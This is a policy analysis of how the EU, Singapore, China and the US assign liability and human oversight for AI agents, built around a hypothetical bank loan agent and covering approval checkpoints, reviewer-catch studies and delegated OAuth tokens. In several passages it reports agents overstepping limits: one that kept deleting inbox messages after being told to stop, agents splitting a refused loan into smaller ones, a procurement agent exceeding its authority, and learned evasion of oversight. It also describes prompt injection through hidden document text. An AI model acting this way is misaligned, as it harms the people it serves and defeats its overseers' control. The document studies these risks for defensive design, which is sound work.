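A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the provider had assessed. Suppose the bank had bought a loan agent that could only recommend a credit limit, and then connected it to the payment system. If the vendor's assessment covered payments, the bank remains a deployer. If it did not, and the connection affects compliance, for instance by weakening human oversight of the agent, the bank becomes the provider. The bank's role depends heavily on an assessment that the vendor wrote before the sale, so a buyer should read it before connecting the agent to other systems.

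Article 25(1) does not apply to agents that stay outside the high-risk class, so a firm can give a purchased coding agent far more power without taking on a provider's high-risk duties.

When responsibility moves to a new provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still give the new provider information, technical access and other help, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If a vendor excludes recruitment from its office agent's permitted uses, the exclusion helps keep the product out of the high-risk class and also frees the vendor from helping a customer who ignores it. A company whose manager asks the agent to rank job applicants could then owe a provider's duties without access to the documents needed to fulfil them.

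### Written agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes used in it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms.

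For the loan agent, the bank would need agreements with the model maker and probably with the credit bureau, since the requirement covers "services" that the system uses, a broad category. The requirement is harder to apply to an agent that finds its own tools. An agent with a browser may consult a website that its provider has never heard of, and the provider cannot sign an agreement in advance with a supplier the agent chooses during a task. The provider could keep the agreements manageable by limiting the agent to a list of approved services.

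Free and open-source tools are exempt from Article 25(4). If the bank's engineers use a free and open-source connector to link the agent to the bank's database, the connector's author has no obligation to the bank under that article. The Act's preamble only encourages such authors to document their work. The bank therefore has to test the connector itself or pay someone to do so.

The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even those released under an open-source licence. Under the Act, the makers of open models do not have to write documentation for firms that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk, but Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement when one of those models is used in a high-risk system. A bank that downloads a model may have no contact with its maker. Perhaps the licence counts as the agreement, though standard open-source licences do not promise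 any assistance and disclaim all warranties.

Article 25 is part of the high-risk rules, so for lending it also waits until December 2027.

### Singapore's allocation inside and outside the firm

Singapore's guidance places responsibility first on the deploying firm. According to IMDA, organisations and people remain accountable for their agents' decisions and actions, however many suppliers are involved. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that they are also legally accountable.

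IMDA suggests dividing the work inside the firm among four groups. Senior decision-makers set the permitted uses and limits on data access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and regularly try to break them. Users attend training, follow the usage policies and report problems. In one of the framework's case studies, PwC Singapore applied a similar division to three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A named owner is accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on access rights, and specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. The team that built the system also watches for changes to the underlying model, a task that could easily be left unassigned when another company owns the model.

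IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers clarify each party's obligations on matters such as security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the terms leave gaps, the customer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. IMDA also recognises that a customer may be able to see little of how a supplier's agent works. The customer should therefore ask for disclosures on what the agent can do and how it handles data, and for technical features such as access keys with limited scope, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. A customer that cannot get these should look for another supplier, build the agent in-house or limit what the agent is used for, for instance by denying it sensitive data.

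Singapore's guidance puts the burden on the buyer. A small retailer cannot negotiate special terms with a large model maker, and the framework gives it no right to any. The retailer can still narrow the agent's job without anyone's consent. The guidance also covers every agent, whereas the EU requires a written agreement only for high-risk systems.

### China's rules for providers and platforms

China's 2023 measures make providers responsible for the content their services generate. A provider must sign service agreements with registered users that set out both sides' rights and obligations. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A firm that sells access to a model through a programming interface also counts as a provider, so it is responsible even if it has no public app.

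These duties suit chatbots better than agents because they address what a service generates, while an agent may cause harm by cancelling an order or changing a record. The Implementation Opinions cover agents but do not bind companies, so when an agent's action causes a loss in China, it is largely up to the courts to decide who is responsible.

### Who pays for the harm

Regulatory duties determine what a firm must do, and liability law determines who compensates the person harmed. A firm that complies with every duty may still have to pay compensation, and a breach of duty does not always give someone a claim.

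The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that the test of defectiveness takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with the product, which could matter a great deal for agents that call one another.

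The EU's revised Product Liability Directive handles supply chains better than the AI Act. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes its manufacturer. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a defendant refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for defects in the software.

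But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, excluding property and data used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, which are the harms an agent usually causes when it books the wrong freight, refuses a loan or reveals a salary. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in national courts, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

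China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, took a different approach on 7 September 2026, when it issued 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI. The court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), notes that China has no dedicated AI law and that the guidance is based on existing laws. The articles are a statement of judicial policy, which guides courts in applying the law but does not create law. Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they still carry "significant practical authority".

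Under the guidance, a person harmed by AI generally has to show that a defendant was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. In Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), the legal scholar Sun Haoliang lists what judges should weigh: the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system is, how far the harm could spread and whether prevention was technically possible. These factors set the standard of care for developers, service providers and users. AI inside a physical product, such as a self-driving car, falls under product liability instead. A software agent that deletes a database has no physical body, but it does more than generate text. The fault rule presumably applies to it, because no law puts it under a stricter one.

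According to Gowling WLG, a court in Hangzhou, China, treated generative AI as a service, so strict product liability did not apply. The chatbot had promised ¥100,000 in compensation if its answer was wrong, but the court held that the promise did not bind the provider because AI cannot act as anyone's representative. A provider can still be liable if it is at fault. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports on a provider held liable for false statements its AI generated.

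Under a Supreme People's Court rule, courts may also excuse a developer that supplies code modules free of charge and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. According to An (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, the drafters reasoned that such developers earn nothing from the licence and generally cannot control what others do with the code. The lawyer You Yunting checked the licences of four Chinese open models for Huxiu's *最高院出台新规* (2026) and found disclaimers but no explanation of functions or risks. The makers may have published those explanations elsewhere, and the rule does not require them to be in the licence. It is less clear whether a complete model counts as a code module.

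In the United States, liability depends largely on state law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and, most importantly when several firms supply one agent, present evidence that someone else was at fault.

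Courts elsewhere have rejected similar excuses without a special statute. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 dismissed Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The Hangzhou case had a different result, but its facts were also different. Air Canada's chatbot was answering customers on the airline's behalf, whereas the Hangzhou chatbot promised money that had nothing to do with its provider's business. A firm that sends its agent to deal with others is closer to Air Canada's position. Liability can also reach the company that built the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that a vendor of screening software had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense.

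### Two agents and one wrong assumption

Suppose an applicant accepts a small loan from the bank but changes her mind before the money arrives. The bank's loan agent, agent A, asks the credit bureau's record-keeping agent, agent B, to close the account and adds the note "no repayments made". Agent B treats an account closed without repayments as a default, and records one. Two months later another lender refuses her a mortgage, and she loses a €5,000 deposit on a flat.

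Agent A had permission to send the request, and agent B had permission to change the record. Technical proof of who authorised the action would confirm both permissions but would not settle who is responsible for the misunderstanding. The table applies each framework to the two firms.

| Framework | The bank, which owns agent A | The credit bureau, which owns agent B | What neither firm owes |
|---|---|---|---|
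| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Provider and deployer duties for a high-risk system, including risk management; a written agreement with the bureau | Its side of the written agreement; no high-risk duties if agent B only keeps records | A specific duty to check that both agents understand a request in the same way |
| Singapore's framework | Accountability for agent A; clear contract terms with the bureau (voluntary) | Accountability for agent B as its deployer (voluntary) | A set division of the loss between them |
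| NIST's framework | Policies for third-party risks (voluntary) | The same (voluntary) | Anything binding |
| Chinese courts | Compensation, unless it proves that it was not at fault | The same | Compensation, if both firms prove this |

The Chinese entries depart from the ordinary rule because the record is personal data, and China's Personal Information Protection Law presumes that whoever handled such data was at fault. The Supreme People's Court's guidance leaves such presumptions in place. If both firms were at fault and their actions combined to cause the harm, Article 1172 of the Civil Code divides the loss according to each firm's responsibility, or equally if the shares are unclear. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains this rule for accidents involving cars with driver assistance. The rule is general law, so a court could also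 apply it to two agents.

The woman would also have a good claim under EU data protection law, which requires accurate records and entitles people to compensation when a violation causes them loss. Each firm that shares responsibility for the same processing is liable for the whole amount unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for what caused the loss. She would not have a good claim under the AI Act, or under the Product Liability Directive, which does not cover a lost deposit. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate, whether a clerk or an agent makes the entry.

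These remedies depend on the victim being a person with a credit file. If the borrower had been a small company that lost a contract because of the false default, most of the data protection claims would be unavailable. The company would have to prove fault under ordinary law against two firms with plausible excuses. The bank could argue that a competent bureau would have asked what the note meant, and the bureau could argue that a competent bank would have used a standard code for a cancelled loan. In California, each firm could still blame the other, though not the autonomy of its own agent. The company would also need both firms' records to find out what had happened.

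### New roles or better contracts

One proposal for closing this gap is to give more parties a legal role. An "agent operator" could be whoever sets a running agent's instructions and permissions and can stop it. A "tool provider" could be whoever offers a service for agents to call, and would have to state what each call does and whether it can be reversed. In the example, both firms are operators. The bureau is also a tool provider, so it should have published what "close" meant and which notes it would treat as a default.

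Osmond and Jego make the main argument for roles like these. They say an agent's autonomy comes from its instructions, access permissions, isolation from other systems and coordinating code, and that definitions that overlook these mechanisms direct liability towards firms that do not control the risk. Blycha and colleagues go further and propose a public registry that would tie every agent to an identified legal person, and contracts that software can check before each action. They argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent was authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under their system, the woman would at least know whom to sue. The system is still a design, and they list empirical validation among the open questions.

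One objection to creating new statutory roles is that contracts can already divide responsibility among the firms. The bank and the bureau do business with each other, and two pages of definitions would have prevented the false default more reliably than a new category in a statute. Contracts can also set spending limits, require confirmation of unusual requests and specify who reimburses whom. Firms can revise them as the technology changes, faster than legislators can amend the AI Act. Singapore relies on contracts, as does the EU in Article 25(4). New roles would also cause disputes about who fits them, especially since one firm may be operator, tool provider and deployer within a single task.

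This argument is persuasive for firms that deal with each other regularly, but contracts have two weaknesses that better drafting won't fix. They generally bind only the firms that sign them, so an agreement that the bureau will reimburse the bank gives the applicant nothing. They also have to be in place before the agents interact. IMDA points to open protocols that let agents communicate and, increasingly, trade. An agent that finds a seller's agent through such a protocol may place an order within seconds, under terms that no person at either firm has read.

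A legislature could address both weaknesses without creating many new roles. It could extend the Product Liability Directive's approach to financial losses from agents, so that the victim could claim the full amount from any firm whose agent contributed, and the firms would divide it by contract. This would be expensive for small suppliers, which might have to pay for a much larger firm's mistake and then try to recover the money. For agents that deal with strangers, a narrower duty to identify the firm behind the agent would probably do more good than a new set of provider obligations.

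## Human approval and the limits of an agent's authority

Human approval is meant to prevent an agent's mistakes. The frameworks in all four jurisdictions provide for human supervision of agents, but in different ways. The EU AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do. China's Implementation Opinions sort decisions by who may make them. Singapore's framework advises companies on where to put checkpoints, while the US framework, from NIST, leaves that choice to each organisation. None of these documents specifies what share of an agent's mistakes the overseer should catch. In experiments published in 2026, people reviewing agents missed many of the agents' mistakes.

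### The overseer in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, so it will cover the bank's loan agent from December 2027. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
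- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employee who monitors loans on a screen without approving any could therefore satisfy the article, as long as this oversight is effective. Effectiveness may be hard to show for an agent that pays out money, because the power to reverse an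 output is less useful after a payment has gone to the wrong account. A credit score, by contrast, can be corrected before anyone acts on it.

Stopping an agent safely also takes some design. If an employee halts the loan agent after it records a loan but before it pays out, the applicant has a debt on file and no money. The scaffolding would have to cancel any waiting tool calls, halt the sub-agents and mark the file as incomplete. It cannot rely on the model to obey an instruction to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

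European standards bodies are drafting a standard that covers human oversight. Nannini and colleagues reported in April that it was still a confidential working draft, which the bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Without the standard, each provider has to decide for itself what counts as effective oversight. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results, could teach an agent to evade oversight.

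### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

A separate rule on human involvement in EU data protection law already applies to the loan agent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

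A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The bank would probably rely on the contract, although it is debatable whether a loan needs a fully automated decision when a clerk could decide instead.

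A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an employee clicks "approve". Guidance from European data protection authorities requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), a British parliamentary committee similarly concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough, and that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government, adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

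A checkpoint before payment protects the bank's money, but it does not help an applicant whom the agent refuses, because she never reaches the payment stage. Article 22 protects that applicant, so the bank also needs a way for her to reach an employee who can change the decision.

### Three kinds of decision in China

Point 6 of China's Implementation Opinions calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. In Geopolitechs' translation, users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them. The agent must not exceed what the user has authorised. Point 10 calls for stronger joint review by people and machines and better ways to intercept and block an agent's actions.

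The Opinions do not assign specific actions to the three groups. A company could do so in a table with one row for each tool. A shopping agent, for example, might compare prices on its own, ask before buying anything and leave any decision to borrow money to its user.

This scheme suits an agent that acts for the person using it, but the loan agent acts for the bank. If the applicant is the "user", the final say cannot mean that she decides whether the bank lends to her. If the bank is the user, she gains nothing from point 6. The final say is also of little use after an irreversible action, so such actions presumably belong in one of the first two groups, though the text does not specify this.

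### Checkpoints in Singapore and oversight modes in the United States

Singapore's framework has the most practical advice on when an agent should need human approval. IMDA suggests checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as making a payment. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's task. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as a price above which the agent must ask for approval.

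The form of approval should fit the decision. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, but someone reviewing a plan may do better to edit it. IMDA recommends short requests with the relevant context instead of long logs. Because people get tired of alerts, it also advises companies to train reviewers to spot common failures, audit regularly whether the oversight works, and add automated monitoring that raises an alarm for problems such as repeated tool call failures. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* describes the checkpoints as a guard against automation bias. That seems optimistic, since the person at the checkpoint is subject to the same bias.

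The OCC, the US bank regulator, distinguishes two modes of human oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, "human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an action before it happens, while "human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. That practical ability is hard to ensure if payments clear within seconds. A bank may choose the level of human involvement based on the potential consequences, the agent's autonomy, the volume of work and whether actions are reversible. The OCC adds that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more direct human oversight and tighter limits on autonomy.

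Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. They should also make someone responsible for overriding or switching off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The framework does not specify when a person should approve an action.

| Framework | What it fixes | What the company decides | Force |
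|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | What overseers must be able to do, and their competence and authority | Which actions need approval | Binding for high-risk systems; from December 2027 for lending |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention on request for significant automated decisions, where the company relies on a contract or consent | How the review works | Binding now |
| China's Opinions, point 6 | Three kinds of decision, with the final say for the user | Which decisions belong to which kind | Not binding on companies by itself |
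| Singapore's framework | Factors to consider when placing checkpoints | The checkpoints | Voluntary |
| OCC's framework | Two modes of oversight and the factors for choosing | The mode | Guidance for examiners; no requirements for banks |
| NIST's framework | A documented process | What the process contains | Voluntary |

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the loan agent pays out 2,000 loans a day and makes an average of 15 tool calls for each. If an employee spends 30 seconds reviewing every call, the work takes

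2,000 × 15 × 30 seconds = 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours a day.

The bank would need 32 people working eight-hour shifts solely on approvals. Approving only the payouts would take about 17 hours of work a day, and approving a tenth of them would take less than two.

A reviewer can compare a name with an account number in thirty seconds, but can't judge whether someone can afford a loan. If a proper review takes five minutes, the bank can properly review a tenth of the payouts in about 17 hours, the same time it would need to spend thirty seconds on every payout.

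Whether the bank should glance at every payout or carefully review a tenth of them depends on whether it can predict where the errors are. Suppose 20 payouts a day are wrong and a glance catches 15% of errors. Glancing at every payout would stop three bad ones a day on average, while a perfect review of a random tenth would stop two. But if the bank selects payouts by warning signs, such as a newly opened account, it might get half of the bad ones into that tenth, and reviewers who caught 80% of those would stop eight. These rates are invented, but the 15% is close to the rate in one large experiment.

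Asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls with each request, which makes automatic approval more likely. In the model, the agent is safest when it asks for approval of only some actions. No human reviewers took part, so the result supports limiting requests in general but doesn't establish how many a bank's agent should send.

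### How many errors reviewers catch

Psychologists studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, but experiments on people who supervise AI agents are recent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment in which the AI company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

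A separate AI classifier that checks each command blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that the testers stopped. That leaves about 110 that neither the classifier nor the testers stopped.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated reviewer its default. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. This could explain some of the low catch rate, but not the fall over a session, since the stakes stayed the same. In the EU, a high-risk agent could use such a classifier to block actions or choose which ones people see, but Article 14 would still require people to be able to oversee the agent.

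Yan found a much higher catch rate. In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the improper ones, letting through 96 of 238. One likely reason for the higher rate is that more than a third of the requests were improper, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of safe ones. The requests in Yan's study also described actions in plain language. Like Anthropic's testers, the bank's reviewers would see few errors, because most payouts would be correct.

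A second group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. These options closely resemble China's three kinds of decision, so the study is a rough test of that scheme for ordinary users. The share of improper actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 improper actions that went through. Sorting decisions therefore gives little protection if users choose "ask" for most of them. A company might get better results by setting the "never" rules itself.

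Approval requests often do not show what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the 105, users had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

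More information does not necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant believed the agent's log, which said it had put three items in a shopping cart, instead of checking the cart itself, which held only two. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

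Confidence was also a poor guide to success in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 participants supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but still did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

Experts can also adopt an agent's view without noticing. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 analysts worked with an agent that favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by a coin flip. The analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Because both options were defensible, the trial measured deference, not whether analysts missed errors. But it raises doubts about whether a loan officer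 who sees the agent's recommendation first can reach the independent view that the British committee wanted.

Asking reviewers to form their own opinion first failed as a remedy in a trial with 48 physicians, which Neely (2026) describes in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers reduced in steps from 90% to zero. In the final block, those who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The system was a classifier, not an agent, and it failed more abruptly than most real systems would.

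People sometimes catch errors that agents miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person detected between 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person could check whether the results made physical sense. The study was observational and did not test approval requests, but it suggests giving reviewers the questions they are better placed to answer. At the bank, an employee might phone an applicant whose story seems odd and leave the arithmetic to software.

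*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies should design for the needs of overseers, with measures such as rotating staff, separating roles and keeping skills in practice. A company that adopts these proposals still needs to find out whether they work. The most direct method is to insert fake errors, as Anthropic did. Airports test their screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. The bank could add a few fake bad payouts each day, make sure that approving one sends no money, and record how many its reviewers catch. The catch rate would be much better evidence than a training certificate or a survey of how confident reviewers feel.

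### Harm spread over several steps

Even a reviewer who judged every action correctly could miss harm that comes from several actions together. Suppose the bank requires approval for loans above €5,000. An applicant asks for €12,000, and the agent opens three loans of €4,000, none of which needs approval. Even if an employee reviewed each loan, it might appear affordable, because the credit bureau would not yet have recorded the other two.

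An agent does not need a harmful goal to go beyond what its user approved. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked. According to the paper, agents are also designed to look for another route when a user refuses a request. An agent that cannot get one large loan approved may therefore try several small ones.

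A person who approves steps one at a time can oversee the whole process only if they compare each step with the earlier ones. A process with 15 steps has 105 pairs to compare (15 × 14 ÷ 2), and comparing pairs may still miss harms that take three or more steps. If dozens of employees share the work, three related loans may each go to a different reviewer.

The experiments by Anthropic and Yan both placed the harm in single actions, so they do not directly test whether people notice harm that no single request reveals. People would presumably do worse in that case. Approving single steps still has some value, because many harmful sequences end in an irreversible action, such as a payment or an email to an outsider. A reviewer who can see the whole history at that point has a chance to stop it. That history should come from the scaffolding's record of tool calls, since the agent's summary may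 be wrong.

### Plans, caps and reversible actions

Instead of approving every action, a person can approve the agent's plan before it starts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is separate from the Singaporean government's framework, lists this option along with letting people modify proposed actions and having agents flag irreversible ones. People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. This does not show that users find more errors in plans, since they may reject a plan because they want something else.

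Some evidence weighs against relying on plans. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. In their second study, people who saw a flowchart of the agent's process found fewer errors than those who saw either of two other displays. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. A plan also leaves out details that matter, such as which account will receive the money. It would be safer to also require new approval when the agent departs from the plan.

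Spending caps do not depend on anyone paying attention. To prevent split loans, the cap has to cover the total for each applicant. A limit of €5,000 per person per month, with approval required for anything more, would have stopped the agent at the second loan. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts regard credit ceilings, limits on computing power, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms as hard constraints that people can still impose on agents. But a cap limits only the kind of loss it measures, so the loan agent could still wrongly refuse a thousand applicants without spending anything.

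The third option is to make actions reversible. The bank could hold each payout for an hour so that an employee or an automated check can cancel it, and the agent could archive files instead of deleting them. A delay would give someone monitoring the agent the practical ability to intervene that the OCC describes, and would make the Article 14 power to reverse an output more useful. Honest borrowers would have to wait, which may be a serious problem for someone who needs the money that day. The delay also helps only if someone or something checks the payouts before it ends.

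Some actions can't be made reversible. Once an agent has emailed a customer's file to a stranger, the bank cannot undo the disclosure. If the agent's job does not require sending files to outsiders, the bank should remove that ability instead of asking an employee to approve each use.

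## Agent identity, permissions and delegation

To stop its loan agent from emailing files to outsiders, the bank must be able to give the agent different permissions from employees who need to send such emails. Many companies cannot do this because their agents use an employee's login or a service account, a software account that several programs may share. The company's records then show only the account. If the agent uses a loan officer's login, its payouts appear to be hers. If it uses a shared service account, a payout could have come from any program with the password, on anyone's instructions.

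*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose developers, short of time, let it reuse a service account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which alone explains what happened.

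NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. Another shortcut is a long-lived API key, in effect a password for software. The key does not prove who is using it, usually gives access to everything a service offers, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. Misuse can therefore be hard to spot. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from CISA and partner agencies warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while appearing legitimate in the audit logs.

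### OAuth and workload identity

Engineers already have standards for most of agent identity, permissions and delegation. For example, websites use OAuth 2.0 when they ask to read someone's calendar. The person signs in with the calendar company, which gives the website a token, a string of characters that gives access to the calendar but not the rest of the account. The website never sees the password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, uses OAuth to authorise agents' access.

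Workload identity establishes which program is making a request. The platform that runs the software checks facts about it, such as which machine it is on, and issues it a short-lived certificate. With SPIFFE, an open framework for these certificates, developers do not need to store a permanent password in the agent's files.

An agent that acts for someone needs both a certificate to identify it and a token to specify what it may do and on whose behalf.

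### A delegated action, step by step

Suppose a loan officer asks the bank's agent to pay out an approved loan of €4,000. In a well-designed system, the payout would go roughly like this:

1. The officer signs in. The bank's authorisation server, which issues the tokens, confirms who she is and that she may approve payouts of up to €50,000.
2. The agent presents its certificate and asks to act for her. The server issues a token that names them both. With this token the agent can read one applicant's file and pay up to €4,000 to the account in that file. The token expires after ten minutes.
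3. The agent starts a sub-agent to check that the account belongs to the applicant. The server exchanges the agent's token for a narrower one, with which the sub-agent can read the account details for one minute and do nothing else.
4. The sub-agent calls the customer database. The database checks the server's signature, the expiry time, whether the token is meant for this database and whether it covers the request. It also checks that the sender holds a matching secret key, so a thief who copied the token from a log could not use it.
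5. The sub-agent confirms the account. The agent then presents its own token to the payment system, which makes the same checks and pays.
6. The server withdraws the agent's token once the payment has gone through. If that fails, the token expires anyway.

The agent's permission should cover only what the officer and the agent are both allowed to do and the task requires. If the officer's limit is €50,000, the agent's is €5,000 and the loan is €4,000, the token should authorize no more than €4,000. Basic OAuth permissions are often too coarse for this, since they may cover payments in general. NIST points to two OAuth extensions: Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions, and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, for the secret-key check in step 4.

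The narrower token protects the bank if someone tricks the sub-agent. An applicant could hide text in a document telling any AI that reads it to send money elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. The sub-agent might try to obey, but the payment system would reject its token.

A withdrawn token may keep working until it expires, because many services check its signature without contacting the server that issued it. This is a good reason to let tokens last minutes rather than months. Withdrawal also does not erase what the agent has already read. If the applicant's account details are in the agent's memory, the bank has to delete them separately.

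WorkOS, which sells identity software, warns that delegation becomes a problem when one agent starts a second and the second calls a third. The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens can list all the earlier agents in a chain, but a service that follows it must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the agent now using it. A database following the standard therefore could not refuse a request because an agent two steps back was untrustworthy. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the context of the original request along the chain and help ensure that permissions shrink at each handover.

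An agent may also act for several people within one task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes. If two officers with different access rights use the same agent, it could reveal to one of them information it obtained while working for the other, even if both of its tokens were valid.

Good credentials also would not stop the agent from splitting one large loan into three small ones. Each payout could have a correct token unless the authorisation server capped the total paid to each applicant.

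### NIST's work on agent identity

The US work began with a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to do this for agent identity. They set no requirements, but they list standards that might help, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and ask the public difficult questions. For example, how can a company limit an agent to the permissions it needs (least privilege) when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do? How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action?

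The paper covers agents inside an organisation, which has more control over them and the systems they use. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work. The bank could therefore expect help with its own agent and sub-agents, but not with an untrusted external agent that contacts it.

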